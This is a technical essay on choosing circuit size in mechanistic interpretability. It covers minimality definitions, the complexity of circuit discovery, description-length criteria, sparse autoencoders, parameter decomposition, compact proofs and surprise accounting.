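In the first column of results, the circuit doubles in size whenever the number of prompts quadruples. With more prompts, the second column rises and the last column falls toward 27, the true number of edges with an effect above 0.036. With 200 prompts, the circuit has 10 edges if the burden of proof is on keeping an edge, but it is the entire model if the burden is on removing one, because the margin of error (0.058) is larger than 0.036 and the data cannot rule out any edge. The minimality test of Shi and colleagues also puts the burden on removal, but it uses the 90th percentile of random edges instead of 0.036.

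More data therefore no longer inflates the circuit, but someone has to choose the smallest effect, here 0.036, because the data can't determine it. Halving it would roughly double the final circuit, from 27 edges to 55. A test against a smallest effect is an edge-score cutoff with an allowance for measurement error. The allowance is useful because it separates edges that are clearly above the cutoff from those that only happened to score well on one set of prompts.

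### Edges that matter in groups

Testing edges one at a time also misses effects that depend on combinations. When either of two edges is enough to preserve the behaviour, each looks unnecessary when tested alone, but deleting both breaks the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls such a pair an OR gate. Standard discovery methods often find only part of an OR gate, so they can leave out important mechanisms and return different circuits on different runs.

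The paper's remedy is to ablate single edges in a working model and also restore single edges in an ablated one. With an OR gate, restoring either edge brings the signal back, so both edges show an effect. With an AND gate, the behaviour needs both edges, so restoring only one does nothing, but ablating either one causes damage.

The opposite problem arises when two components cancel each other. Deleting only one leaves the other's effect uncancelled, so both look essential, although the circuit would work just as well with both removed. Whether such a circuit counts as minimal depends on the definition of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four definitions in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* and illustrate them with a small logical network.

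The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂.
- v₂ and v₃ both output x₁.
- v₄ and v₅ both output x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 when the two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal.
- v₆ outputs x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0.

The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Identical signals cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the result is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it also outputs x₂ for every input.

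| Type of minimality | Condition, for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

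The full network is quasi-minimal because removing v₁ breaks it, even though v₆ does nothing. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example, but that circuit is also locally minimal. The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ breaks if any one component is removed, but still works if v₂ and v₃ are both removed. No component or group of components can be removed from the circuit of v₂ and v₄, because together they compute x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which equals x₂, and neither computes x₂ alone. This circuit is still twice as large as the smallest one, which is v₁ alone, and shares no components with it.

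Applying a faithfulness threshold to a ranking guarantees only the weakest of these properties. If the top 1,000 edges reach a threshold of 85% and the top 999 do not, removing the lowest-ranked edge takes the circuit below the threshold, but any of the other 999 might still be dispensable.

### Counterexamples to the 2022 criteria

Wang and colleagues defined minimality differently when they introduced the IOI circuit. In their definition, a component belongs if removing it changes the score substantially once some set of other components is gone. Their completeness criterion requires the circuit and the full model to keep similar scores whichever set of circuit components the researcher removes from both. Niels and Iván show in a LessWrong analysis that both definitions can give strange results.

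Their main example is a model that adds the outputs of three components. Component A does the task perfectly, another always outputs −1, and the third always outputs +1. The constants cancel, so the full model scores 1. If only one constant is present, the sum is wrong and the score is 0.

The full model is trivially faithful and complete. It is also minimal by the 2022 definition, because removing any one component brings the score to 0. But A alone also meets all three criteria, so a circuit that meets them can contain a smaller circuit that does too. In Hadad and colleagues' terms, the full model is locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

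A circuit containing A and the −1 component scores 0 while the model scores 1, so it fails the completeness criterion. Removing the −1 component leaves only A, which passes. Removing a component can therefore make a circuit complete, although "incomplete" normally means that something is missing.

Whether a circuit counts as minimal can also depend on how finely the researcher divides the model. The full model is not minimal if the researcher treats the two constants as one component, because that component can be removed without any loss, but it becomes minimal if they are treated as separate components. A circuit with superfluous heads could therefore count as minimal once the researcher divides the heads into smaller parts.

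The example assumes zero ablation. Replacing activations with values from another prompt would leave both constants unchanged, so deleting either would have no effect and the test would show that both are unnecessary. Under other kinds of ablation, components that vary with the input and cancel, such as v₂ and v₃ in the logical network, can cause the same problem.

The 2022 definition has an advantage when a model contains backups. Niels and Iván describe a model that needs component A and either B₁ or B₂, where B₂ takes over only if B₁ is missing. All three components belong under the 2022 definition, because B₂ matters once B₁ is gone. The three-component circuit is not minimal under the three stricter definitions of Hadad and colleagues, because it works without B₂. Whether to count backups depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain, and the choice can change the circuit's size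 by a large factor in a redundant model.

### The cost of finding a minimal circuit

The weaker properties take little computation to guarantee. Hadad and colleagues analyse several search procedures that start from the full model and remove parts as long as the circuit stays faithful. For a graph of 32,491 edges, a binary search along a fixed ordering finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about 15 checks. Testing each edge once takes 32,491 checks. Repeating that pass until no single edge can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit, but takes about 528 million checks in the worst case.

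A single pass can guarantee subset-minimality if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Ordinary measurements are often not monotonic, as the dips in Elimadi's curves show.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when components are added back. The test requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's for every input in a continuous range and every combination of replacement values in a range at least as wide. That range includes the values an ablated component would normally compute, so the circuit has already passed every case that restoring the component could create.

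Finding the smallest circuit is much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that deciding whether a multilayer perceptron (a plain feed-forward network) has a faithful circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete, even if the circuit has to match the network on only one input. The proof treats individual neurons as components and uses zero ablation. A proposed circuit is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

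If the circuit must match on all possible inputs, the problem is in a still harder class (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), where even checking a proposed circuit can be difficult. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also show that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest size. They do give a fast algorithm for finding a quasi-minimal circuit for a single input.

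They argue that ACDC, which also runs quickly, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones in general. This may explain some of the superfluous parts in published circuits. Their proofs concern the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier, though they think the evidence so far is against this. The version with one input can at least be translated into a standard logic problem that has good solvers.

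Hadad and colleagues use such a solver to find the smallest faithful circuit, or a lower limit on its size. When the faithfulness test is monotonic, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. In the model with A, B₁ and B₂, A alone is one blocking set, and B₁ and B₂ together are another. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, so the smallest selection that does this, such as A and B₁, is also the smallest faithful circuit. If the search has found only some of the blocking sets, the smallest selection that covers those still gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. A researcher can then say how much larger a circuit might be than the smallest one, which a faithfulness curve doesn't show.

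So far the method works only on small networks. The four image models tested had between 8 and 72 components. On handwritten digits, certifying a circuit against small changes to the input took about 10 minutes, compared with a third of a second for a search that checked sampled inputs. For the largest model, certification took about 50 minutes. Certification guarantees that a circuit stays faithful throughout the chosen range of inputs, whereas only 10–47% of the circuits from the faster search did, depending on the model.

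### The yes-or-no test

All four definitions assume that a circuit is either faithful or not. In practice, faithfulness is a matter of degree, so researchers have to set a tolerance before searching for a minimal circuit. The smallest circuit that reaches 85% faithfulness and the smallest that reaches 95% are both minimal in the strongest sense, even if the second has many times as many edges.

Hadad and colleagues experimented on a digit-recognition network with 31 neurons. With sampled inputs, the same search returned circuits that averaged 5, 13 or 26 neurons, depending on which of three measures of output error it used. In another experiment, the certified circuits grew from an average of 11 neurons to 23 when they kept the measure and the tolerance fixed but widened the range of inputs that supplied the replacement values.

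## Minimising description length

Description length seems to offer a way to choose a circuit without first setting an error tolerance. The researcher measures the circuit and its errors, both in bits, and chooses the circuit with the smallest total. One bit of circuit counts the same as one bit of error, so there appears to be no weighting to choose.

### The two-part code

Statisticians call this rule the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain it as a message from Alice to Bob. Bob has a list of inputs, and Alice wants to send him the label of each one. She first sends a model that predicts labels from inputs, then whatever Bob needs to turn the predictions into the exact labels. The length of the message is

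$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{data given model})$$

Sending an outcome that the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. A more detailed model lengthens the part of the message that describes the model and shortens the part that describes the data. The best model gives the shortest total message.

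Suppose Alice wants to encode 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Without a model, she needs 1,000 bits. If she uses 10 bits to state the bias, the tosses take about 469 bits, for a total of 479. Stating separate biases for the odd and even tosses would take another 10 bits but save less than one bit on average, because the two halves differ only by chance. The total would rise, so she stops at one bias. The principle gives a stopping point here because only real regularities save more bits than they take to describe.

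For a circuit, the inputs are the prompts and the labels are the full model's answers. Alice sends the circuit, then encodes the answers with the circuit's probabilities. Encoding the answers this way takes more bits than using the full model's probabilities. The average excess per prompt is the KL divergence, which many circuit studies already report.

### Kolmogorov's line between structure and noise

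In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a general account of how complex a model should be. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the data x. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of tosses.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out the consequences. A model in this theory is a set S of possible data that includes x. Alice sends a program that lists the set, then the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits. The structure function gives the shortest possible second part when the model may take at most α bits:

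$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

The total, α + h(α), cannot fall below K(x) by more than a small constant, because the two parts together describe x. The simplest model whose total reaches K(x) is the minimal sufficient statistic. Its α bits contain all the structure in the data, and the remaining bits are noise.

A 1,000-bit string is made by tossing a coin 500 times and writing each result twice. The set of all 1,000-bit strings, used as a model, takes almost no bits to state but leaves 1,000 bits to send. If the rule "every bit appears twice" takes 40 bits to state, it leaves 500, for a total of 540. Adding the first coin toss to the model lengthens it to 41 bits and leaves 499, so the total is still 540. Each further toss also adds one bit to the model and removes one from the remainder, so the string's structure takes only 40 bits to describe.

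Minimising description length would replace the search for an elbow with a definite criterion for circuit size, but it would not guarantee a small circuit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, within some obvious constraints and up to a small margin, the structure function can have any shape. As the model grows, the total description length may drop to K(x) suddenly, or it may fall slowly until the model contains nearly all the information in the data. In the second case, no small model captures all the structure in the data.

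Nobody can compute the minimal sufficient statistic in general either. During a search for the shortest program, some candidates will still be running, and no method can always tell whether they will stop. A researcher can therefore keep finding shorter two-part descriptions without learning how close the best one is to the shortest. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, even knowing K(x) would not be enough to calculate where the structure in x ends and the noise begins.

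A practical method has to restrict the models it considers and fix a code for them. *Local Compositional Complexity* (Mahon, 2025) does this for text, images and sound, using tree-like models that combine nearby parts. The method searches for the shortest total description and counts only the structured part as complexity, so random noise gets a long description but almost no complexity. The result depends on the family of models, and Mahon notes that many families give very short descriptions to some data that look random to people. The amount of structure found also generally grows with the amount of data, and both problems matter more for circuits.

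### The price of an edge

Circuit studies seem to count edges or components rather than bits, so there is no standard code. Senthil Kumar defends the edge count as a practical proxy for interpretability, because a circuit's size limits which checks are possible. A 13-edge circuit has 8,192 subsets of edges, few enough to test them all, while a 400-edge circuit has 2⁴⁰⁰.

The obvious code names the edges in the circuit. There are as many possible circuits of *k* edges as there are ways to choose *k* edges from 32,491, so naming one takes

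$$\log_2 \binom{32{,}491}{k} \text{ bits,}$$

plus at most 15 bits to state *k*. For the sizes at which faithfulness on Elimadi's IOI curve passed various thresholds, the costs are:

| Edges kept | Bits needed to name them |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 3,800 |
| 1,000 | about 6,440 |
| 4,000 | about 17,480 |
| 16,000 | about 32,480 |
| 32,491 | 0 |

The number of bits needed to specify which edges a circuit keeps rises until the circuit contains half the edges, then falls, because listing the few edges left out takes fewer bits than listing the many kept. The full model needs no bits, since there is only one way to keep every edge. It also makes no errors, so if a circuit's description specifies only which edges it keeps, minimising the total description length always selects the full model.

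Description length also depends on the language used to describe the circuit. Naming Wang and colleagues' 26 heads among the 144 in GPT-2 Small takes about 95 bits. A circuit that keeps whole heads takes far fewer bits to name than an arbitrary set of edges, even if it contains more edges.

A usable code therefore has to charge for what each edge does. An explanation of a circuit says what each edge carries and how the receiving component uses it, and a reader has to absorb this for every edge kept. The next example is invented. It charges a flat 10 bits per edge for the name and the explanation together, and offers four circuits:

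| Edges | Cost of the circuit, in bits | Error, in bits per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 4,000 | 40,000 | 0.05 |
| 32,491 (full model) | 324,910 | 0 |

Alice pays for the circuit once and for the errors on every prompt, so the total depends on how many prompts there are. Going from 500 edges to 1,000 costs 5,000 bits and saves 0.30 bits per prompt, which pays off after 5,000 / 0.30 ≈ 16,700 prompts. The totals, in bits, are:

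| Prompts | 500 edges | 1,000 edges | 4,000 edges | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | **10,000** | 12,000 | 40,500 | 324,910 |
| 100,000 | 55,000 | **30,000** | 45,000 | 324,910 |
| 1,000,000 | 505,000 | 210,000 | **90,000** | 324,910 |
| 10,000,000 | 5,005,000 | 2,010,000 | 540,000 | **324,910** |

The 500-edge circuit is best below about 16,700 prompts, the 1,000-edge circuit from there to 200,000, the 4,000-edge circuit from there to about 5.7 million, and the whole model beyond that.

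Changing the price has the same effect as changing the number of prompts. At 20 bits per edge, all three crossing points double. With *b* bits per edge, *n* prompts and an error of E(k) bits per prompt, the total is *bk* + *n*E(k). Dividing by *b* gives

$$k + \frac{n}{b}\,E(k),$$

which is a sparsity penalty with *n*/*b* as the weight on error. The earlier proof about exchange rates applies unchanged, so on a smooth convex frontier every size is best for some combination of prompts and price. Measuring everything in bits fixes the rate at one for one, but the researcher still chooses how many prompts to count and how many bits an edge costs.

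### The same calculation on a measured curve

Elimadi's IOI curve for the standard model gives a rough estimate of how large these numbers can be in practice. The published values are faithfulness scores, so converting them to bits requires assumptions. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.56 on every prompt, full ablation changes it to −3.56, and only the two names matter.

| Edges | F | Estimated error, in bits per prompt |
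|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.139 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.015 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.0004 |

An explanation with no edges, which assigns equal probability to both names, has an error of 0.82 bits. At 10 bits per edge, this empty explanation gives the shortest total description up to about 7,500 prompts. The 512-edge circuit is then best up to about 42,000 prompts, and the 1,000-edge circuit up to at least several hundred thousand. The upper limit for the 1,000-edge circuit is probably between one and three million prompts, but it is sensitive to rounding because it depends on the small difference between 0.87 and 0.89.

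The 200 prompts on which Elimadi measured the curve would therefore be too few to justify any circuit, while Wang and colleagues' 100,000 would justify 1,000 edges. In an ordinary statistical problem the number of observations is fixed, but a researcher can generate as many IOI prompts as their templates allow.

The estimate also shows that gains in the upper part of a faithfulness curve save few bits. Going from 512 to 1,000 edges saves 0.117 bits per prompt, while adding the remaining 31,491 edges saves only another 0.023. Once a circuit gives the right name a high probability, further improvements to the logit difference hardly shorten the message. A researcher who cares about the logit difference itself would need a different code for the errors.

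### A price that depends on precision

Using a fixed 10 bits per edge is also a simplification, because a more precise description of an edge takes more bits. Yang and colleagues note that a two-part code for a neural network has to round the parameters to some precision, and that the choice of precision affects the balance between model and data. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) shows how the best precision depends on the amount of data. The tolerance for error in the model should shrink in proportion to 1/*n*, because *n* observations can't justify finer distinctions than that. The number of bits needed to describe the model then grows with the logarithm of *n*.

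This slows the circuit's growth but doesn't stop it. If the error increases with the square of the rounding step, each fourfold increase in prompts justifies one more bit for each number in the description. Going from 16,700 to 5.7 million prompts would then add about four bits per number, while the number of bits saved by a more accurate circuit would grow 340-fold.

The coin example shows why the same growth causes no trouble in ordinary statistics. A second bias for the even tosses saves less than one bit on average, however many tosses there are, which is never enough to offset the bits needed to specify it. But an edge with a small but real effect saves a little on every prompt, so enough prompts will justify including it, just as they will make its effect significant in a test.

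Yang and colleagues favour a different code, the prequential code, which avoids having to decide how many bits each parameter counts for. Alice and Bob agree on a training procedure in advance. Alice sends the labels in blocks, and both retrain the model after each block and use it to encode the next. She never sends any parameters, because Bob can reproduce them. A similar procedure could compare two methods of finding circuits by how well each predicts the model's answers on new prompts. But it would score the method over a whole series of circuits, and would not give a description length for the one circuit that someone wants to interpret.

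### Whether a network's behaviour contains noise

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the same two-part code but keep its two terms separate. They treat the network's behaviour as the data and an explanation as the model. The length of the explanation is its complexity, and the bits needed to correct it measure its lack of faithfulness. In statistics, adding the two terms guards against fitting noise, but a researcher studying a network has its exact weights, so there is no noise to fit. Gauderis and colleagues therefore look for the least complex explanation that meets a faithfulness threshold set by the user.

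In the invented example, a limit of 0.20 bits of error per prompt selects 1,000 edges and a limit of 0.10 selects 4,000, whether there are ten thousand prompts or ten million. The number of prompts no longer affects the choice, but the limit reintroduces a faithfulness threshold, and the theory doesn't determine its level.

Their argument correctly identifies the main difficulty, which is that a longer explanation of a deterministic network is always worth the added length. But some noise remains, because the prompts are a sample and a circuit can fit their peculiarities. Testing on new prompts guards against this. Kolmogorov's theory also separates structure from noise without assuming any randomness in the source. It defines noise as whatever has no shorter description, and a deterministic network could contain thousands of small, patternless contributions that fit this definition. A line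 between mechanism and noise might therefore exist even in a network with exactly known weights, but the theory offers no way to compute it.

Gauderis and colleagues also ask for more than matching outputs. An explanation has to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, within a tolerance, so that someone can combine the parts to recover the behaviour of the whole. They split the cost of the explanation into three parts:

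- the wiring, meaning how the components connect
- the components themselves, meaning the function each one computes
- the interpretation, meaning how hard it is to relate those functions to human concepts

Dividing a component into simpler parts shortens the description of the components but lengthens the description of the wiring. The best level of detail is the point where further division would add more to the wiring description than it would save on the components. Counting edges cannot determine whether to model GPT-2 Small with 2,041 edges or 32,491, but a code that describes both wiring and components could compare the two graphs by total length.

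The answer still depends on the code. Every code corresponds to a probability distribution and gives shorter descriptions to whatever is more likely under it. Gauderis and colleagues recommend a distribution that favours representations people are expected to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code ranks models in the same order as their difficulty for people, then any change that shortens a model's description without altering its behaviour also makes the overall explanation more concise. Whether a given code ranks models this way is an empirical question about readers that the theory does not settle.

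### Choosing the size of an autoencoder

Researchers have used description length to choose settings for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents the activity in one layer of another model as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its designer chooses how many features the dictionary contains and how many may be active at once. A larger dictionary usually needs fewer active features for the same accuracy.

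Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, estimate the cost of describing one token's activity as

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits each, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw values at the same precision takes 5,376.

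At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature would be active at a time. The published figure for this case is 13,993 bits, but it appears to come from multiplying the two terms that the formula adds. The formula gives 7 + 1,999, or about 2,006 bits. The ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest description of the three, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours it because it is approximate, explaining 93% of the variance, while the other two lose nothing.

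These figures leave out the dictionary because Alice sends it only once. At 8 bits per number, a dictionary of 25,000 features with 768 values each would take about 154 million bits. The savings over sending raw values would make up for this after about 39,000 tokens, which is very little text for a language model. For a small data set, leaving out the dictionary could change the choice.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits, varying the dictionary size but keeping the error the same. The shortest description came from an intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes. With more features active at once, they looked like small fragments of digits, and with fewer they looked like whole digits from the data set. The stroke-like features are the most useful of these for explaining how digits are put together, so minimising description length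 picked a sensible dictionary size in this experiment.

Description length can also disagree with sparsity. Suppose two independent features, A and B, are each present half the time. An autoencoder with one entry for each feature has one active entry on average and needs 2 bits to say which features are present. With separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both", the average falls to 0.75 active entries, but coding each entry separately takes about 2.4 bits. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the three entries even though their description is longer. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that description length can favour the three entries too when A and B usually occur together.

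The method worked on the digits after the researchers had fixed the mean squared error by hand at 0.0150. An autoencoder can reach that error at a range of sizes, because the dictionary can grow while the number of active features shrinks, and description length can be used to choose among them. Circuits taken from a single ranking don't offer this trade-off. If every edge takes the same number of bits to describe, then among the circuits that meet a faithfulness threshold, the one with the fewest edges has the shortest description, so converting edges to bits doesn't change the choice. Description length could help only in comparing circuits built from different kinds of parts.

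### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies the principle to the network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) divides the weights into components that add up to the original network. Based on minimum description length, the method aims to make each component as simple as possible and to use as few components as possible for any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models up to a small error.

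In practice, the method trains the components with three separate losses, for faithfulness, minimality and simplicity. It also fixes how many components may be active in each batch of data. Braun and colleagues list making the method less sensitive to such settings as a next step. A successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), no longer fixes the number of active components, but its loss has three adjustable weights, which the researchers set using heuristics.

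In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method found about 10,000 usable subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. The loss has five weighted terms. The coefficients include 0.5 for each of the two accuracy terms, 0.0002 for the penalty on the number of subcomponents in use, and 0.0001 for the penalty on using the same one often. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the penalty on the number in use as one of the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once.

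A literal two-part code could not replace these coefficients. Naming 205 subcomponents out of 10,000 takes about 1,440 bits, while sending the next token without a model takes less than 16, because the vocabulary has 50,277 entries. If a bit of description counted the same as a bit of prediction, the code would never select any subcomponents when applied to one token at a time. The description is valuable because it explains how the model computes its answer, and the number of bits needed to send the answer does not measure that value.

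The chosen coefficients also leave a noticeable error. With only the subcomponents that mattered switched on, the model's loss on new text rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. A lower penalty would presumably keep more subcomponents and reduce the error.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a description-length rule more directly when they group subcomponents into larger components. Each time a group is in use, the code charges for naming it and for describing every piece it contains:

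$$\text{cost} = \sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

Here *k* is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group *i* is in use, and rᵢ is its number of rank-one pieces, the simplest matrices the method works with. The algorithm merges groups step by step, and the researchers take the grouping at which further merging stops reducing the total description length. The principle is meant to provide this kind of stopping point, but here it depends on α, the length assigned to describing a piece, which is a free parameter.

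With 10,000 groups, the rule merges two single pieces that are in use equally often if one is in use more than α / (α + 6.64) of the time that the other is. This threshold is 13% when α is 1 and 60% when α is 10. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune α carefully, partly because the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable.

They also doubt that their method minimises the right description. It shortens the list of parameters a model uses on an input, but they want a short description of the computation those parameters carry out. They regard the first as a proxy for the second and say that no principled, general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity exists yet. They suggest that future versions predict a cut-off for each subcomponent instead of classifying it as important or unimportant. One decomposition could then give a short, approximate description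 or a long, accurate one, depending on how much detail the reader wants.

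## Proof length and surprise accounting

Researchers can also judge an explanation by what it lets them show about the model. For example, if they understand how a network works, they may be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a model small enough that they could also check every input.

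### From the trivial proof to brute force

The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points. On average, the copies were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

Each proof establishes a minimum accuracy for one copy. A program computes the minimum from the weights, and a general argument shows that the result never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the program is nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations it performs.

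The trivial proof takes almost no computation and establishes only that accuracy is at least 0%. Brute force runs the model on every sequence and gives the exact accuracy after about 140 trillion operations (2⁴⁷). Between these extremes, Gross and colleagues devised 101 strategies that use some knowledge of the model.

The cubic proof uses the fact that the output is a sum of separate contributions. It shows that the model is right on a sequence if it is right on a set of simplified versions of that sequence, each with at most three distinct numbers. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of the fourth power.

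The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. These proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by assuming the worst case for several parts of the model separately.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
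| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the values still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the proof is right about the model's structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 logits for each of the 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values.

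### Shorter proofs and better understanding

Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, but part of it may hold by construction, since a proof that treats many inputs alike has fewer cases to check, which shortens it, and fewer values to fill in, which leaves less unexplained. The pattern is weaker among the sub-cubic proofs. The one with simplified attention scores leaves about half as much unexplained as the standard one but takes about twice as many operations.

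Comparing proofs of similar length gives more direct evidence. The last proof in the table finds the worst case for each of two terms separately, even when both depend on the same number and their worst cases occur at different values of it. The standard sub-cubic proof moves most of this shared dependence into one term, which works because the researchers knew which parts of the model hardly vary. This raises the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% at about the same length.

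The minimum also depended on the quality of the explanation. Some of the proofs replace the head's attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. The same proof generally gave a higher minimum for copies that fitted this pattern more closely.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation with the worst possible replacement values. A faithfulness score measures how well a circuit performs under typical replacements, while a proof must allow for every way the unexplained parts could interfere. When the researchers approximated three of the model's matrices separately, each error was small, but they could not rule out that the errors reinforced one another. The worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proven accuracy useless even though the approximation described the model well.

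The proofs form a frontier like that of faithfulness and circuit size, and the method gives no reason to prefer one point on it. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and loses 4.6 percentage points. Moving from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof cuts it by another factor of 16 and loses 25 points. On a logarithmic scale of operations, the elbow is at the cubic proof, which is the better choice for a guarantee. But the cubic proof uses only a little of what the researchers knew, while the sub-cubic proofs needed all of it to establish anything useful, so a sub-cubic proof shows more about how the model works.

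### Guessing instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group working on the theory of AI alignment, funded the project but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. Its main objection, given in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), is that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. Nobody has proved, for example, that zeros make up a tenth of the digits of π, although treating the digits as random immediately gives that estimate.

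ARC therefore proposes heuristic explanations, which give a best guess based on the structure pointed out so far and the assumption that there is no other. The guess can change when someone points out more structure. Researchers already reason this way about circuits when they assume that no unexamined neuron cancels the one they describe. For the model that picks the largest number, ARC's heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proven minimums were.

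To score such an explanation, ARC adds two quantities, both in bits:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the features of the network that had to turn out a particular way for the explanation to hold, and corresponds to the length of a proof. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation, and corresponds to how loose the proven lower bound is. As with a two-part code, the best explanation has the lowest total.

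### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a small logic circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed two halves, each made of seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the halves. Some connections also have NOT gates, which reverse the signal. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| Structure pointed out | Explanation, in bits | Remaining surprise, in bits | Total |
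|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

1. **No explanation.** Each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so their all being TRUE is worth 256 bits of surprise.
2. **The final gate.** An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible input pairs. Each TRUE output is now worth log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and noticing that the gate is OR instead of AND costs one bit.
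3. **The NOT gates.** On the connections from the eight inputs, a NOT gate in one half always corresponds to a missing one in the other. On later connections, the two halves match. Checking all 15 pairs of connections costs 15 bits. The two halves therefore start with opposite signals, but as long as the AND and OR gates seem random, the expected correlation halves at every layer, from −1 to −0.125 at the final gate. The chance of TRUE rises only from 75% to about 78%.
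4. **The AND and OR gates.** Every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Checking the seven pairs costs seven bits. Together with the NOT gates, this makes one half the exact negation of the other, and a statement OR its negation is always TRUE.

The third step adds 15 bits to the explanation and reduces the remaining surprise by 15.08 bits, a net gain of less than a tenth of a bit. A researcher who stopped when the gains flattened would have stopped here, one step before the complete explanation. Kneedle, an elbow rule, does worse. When explanation length in bits replaces circuit size, it selects only the final OR gate, even if the plot includes the complete explanation.

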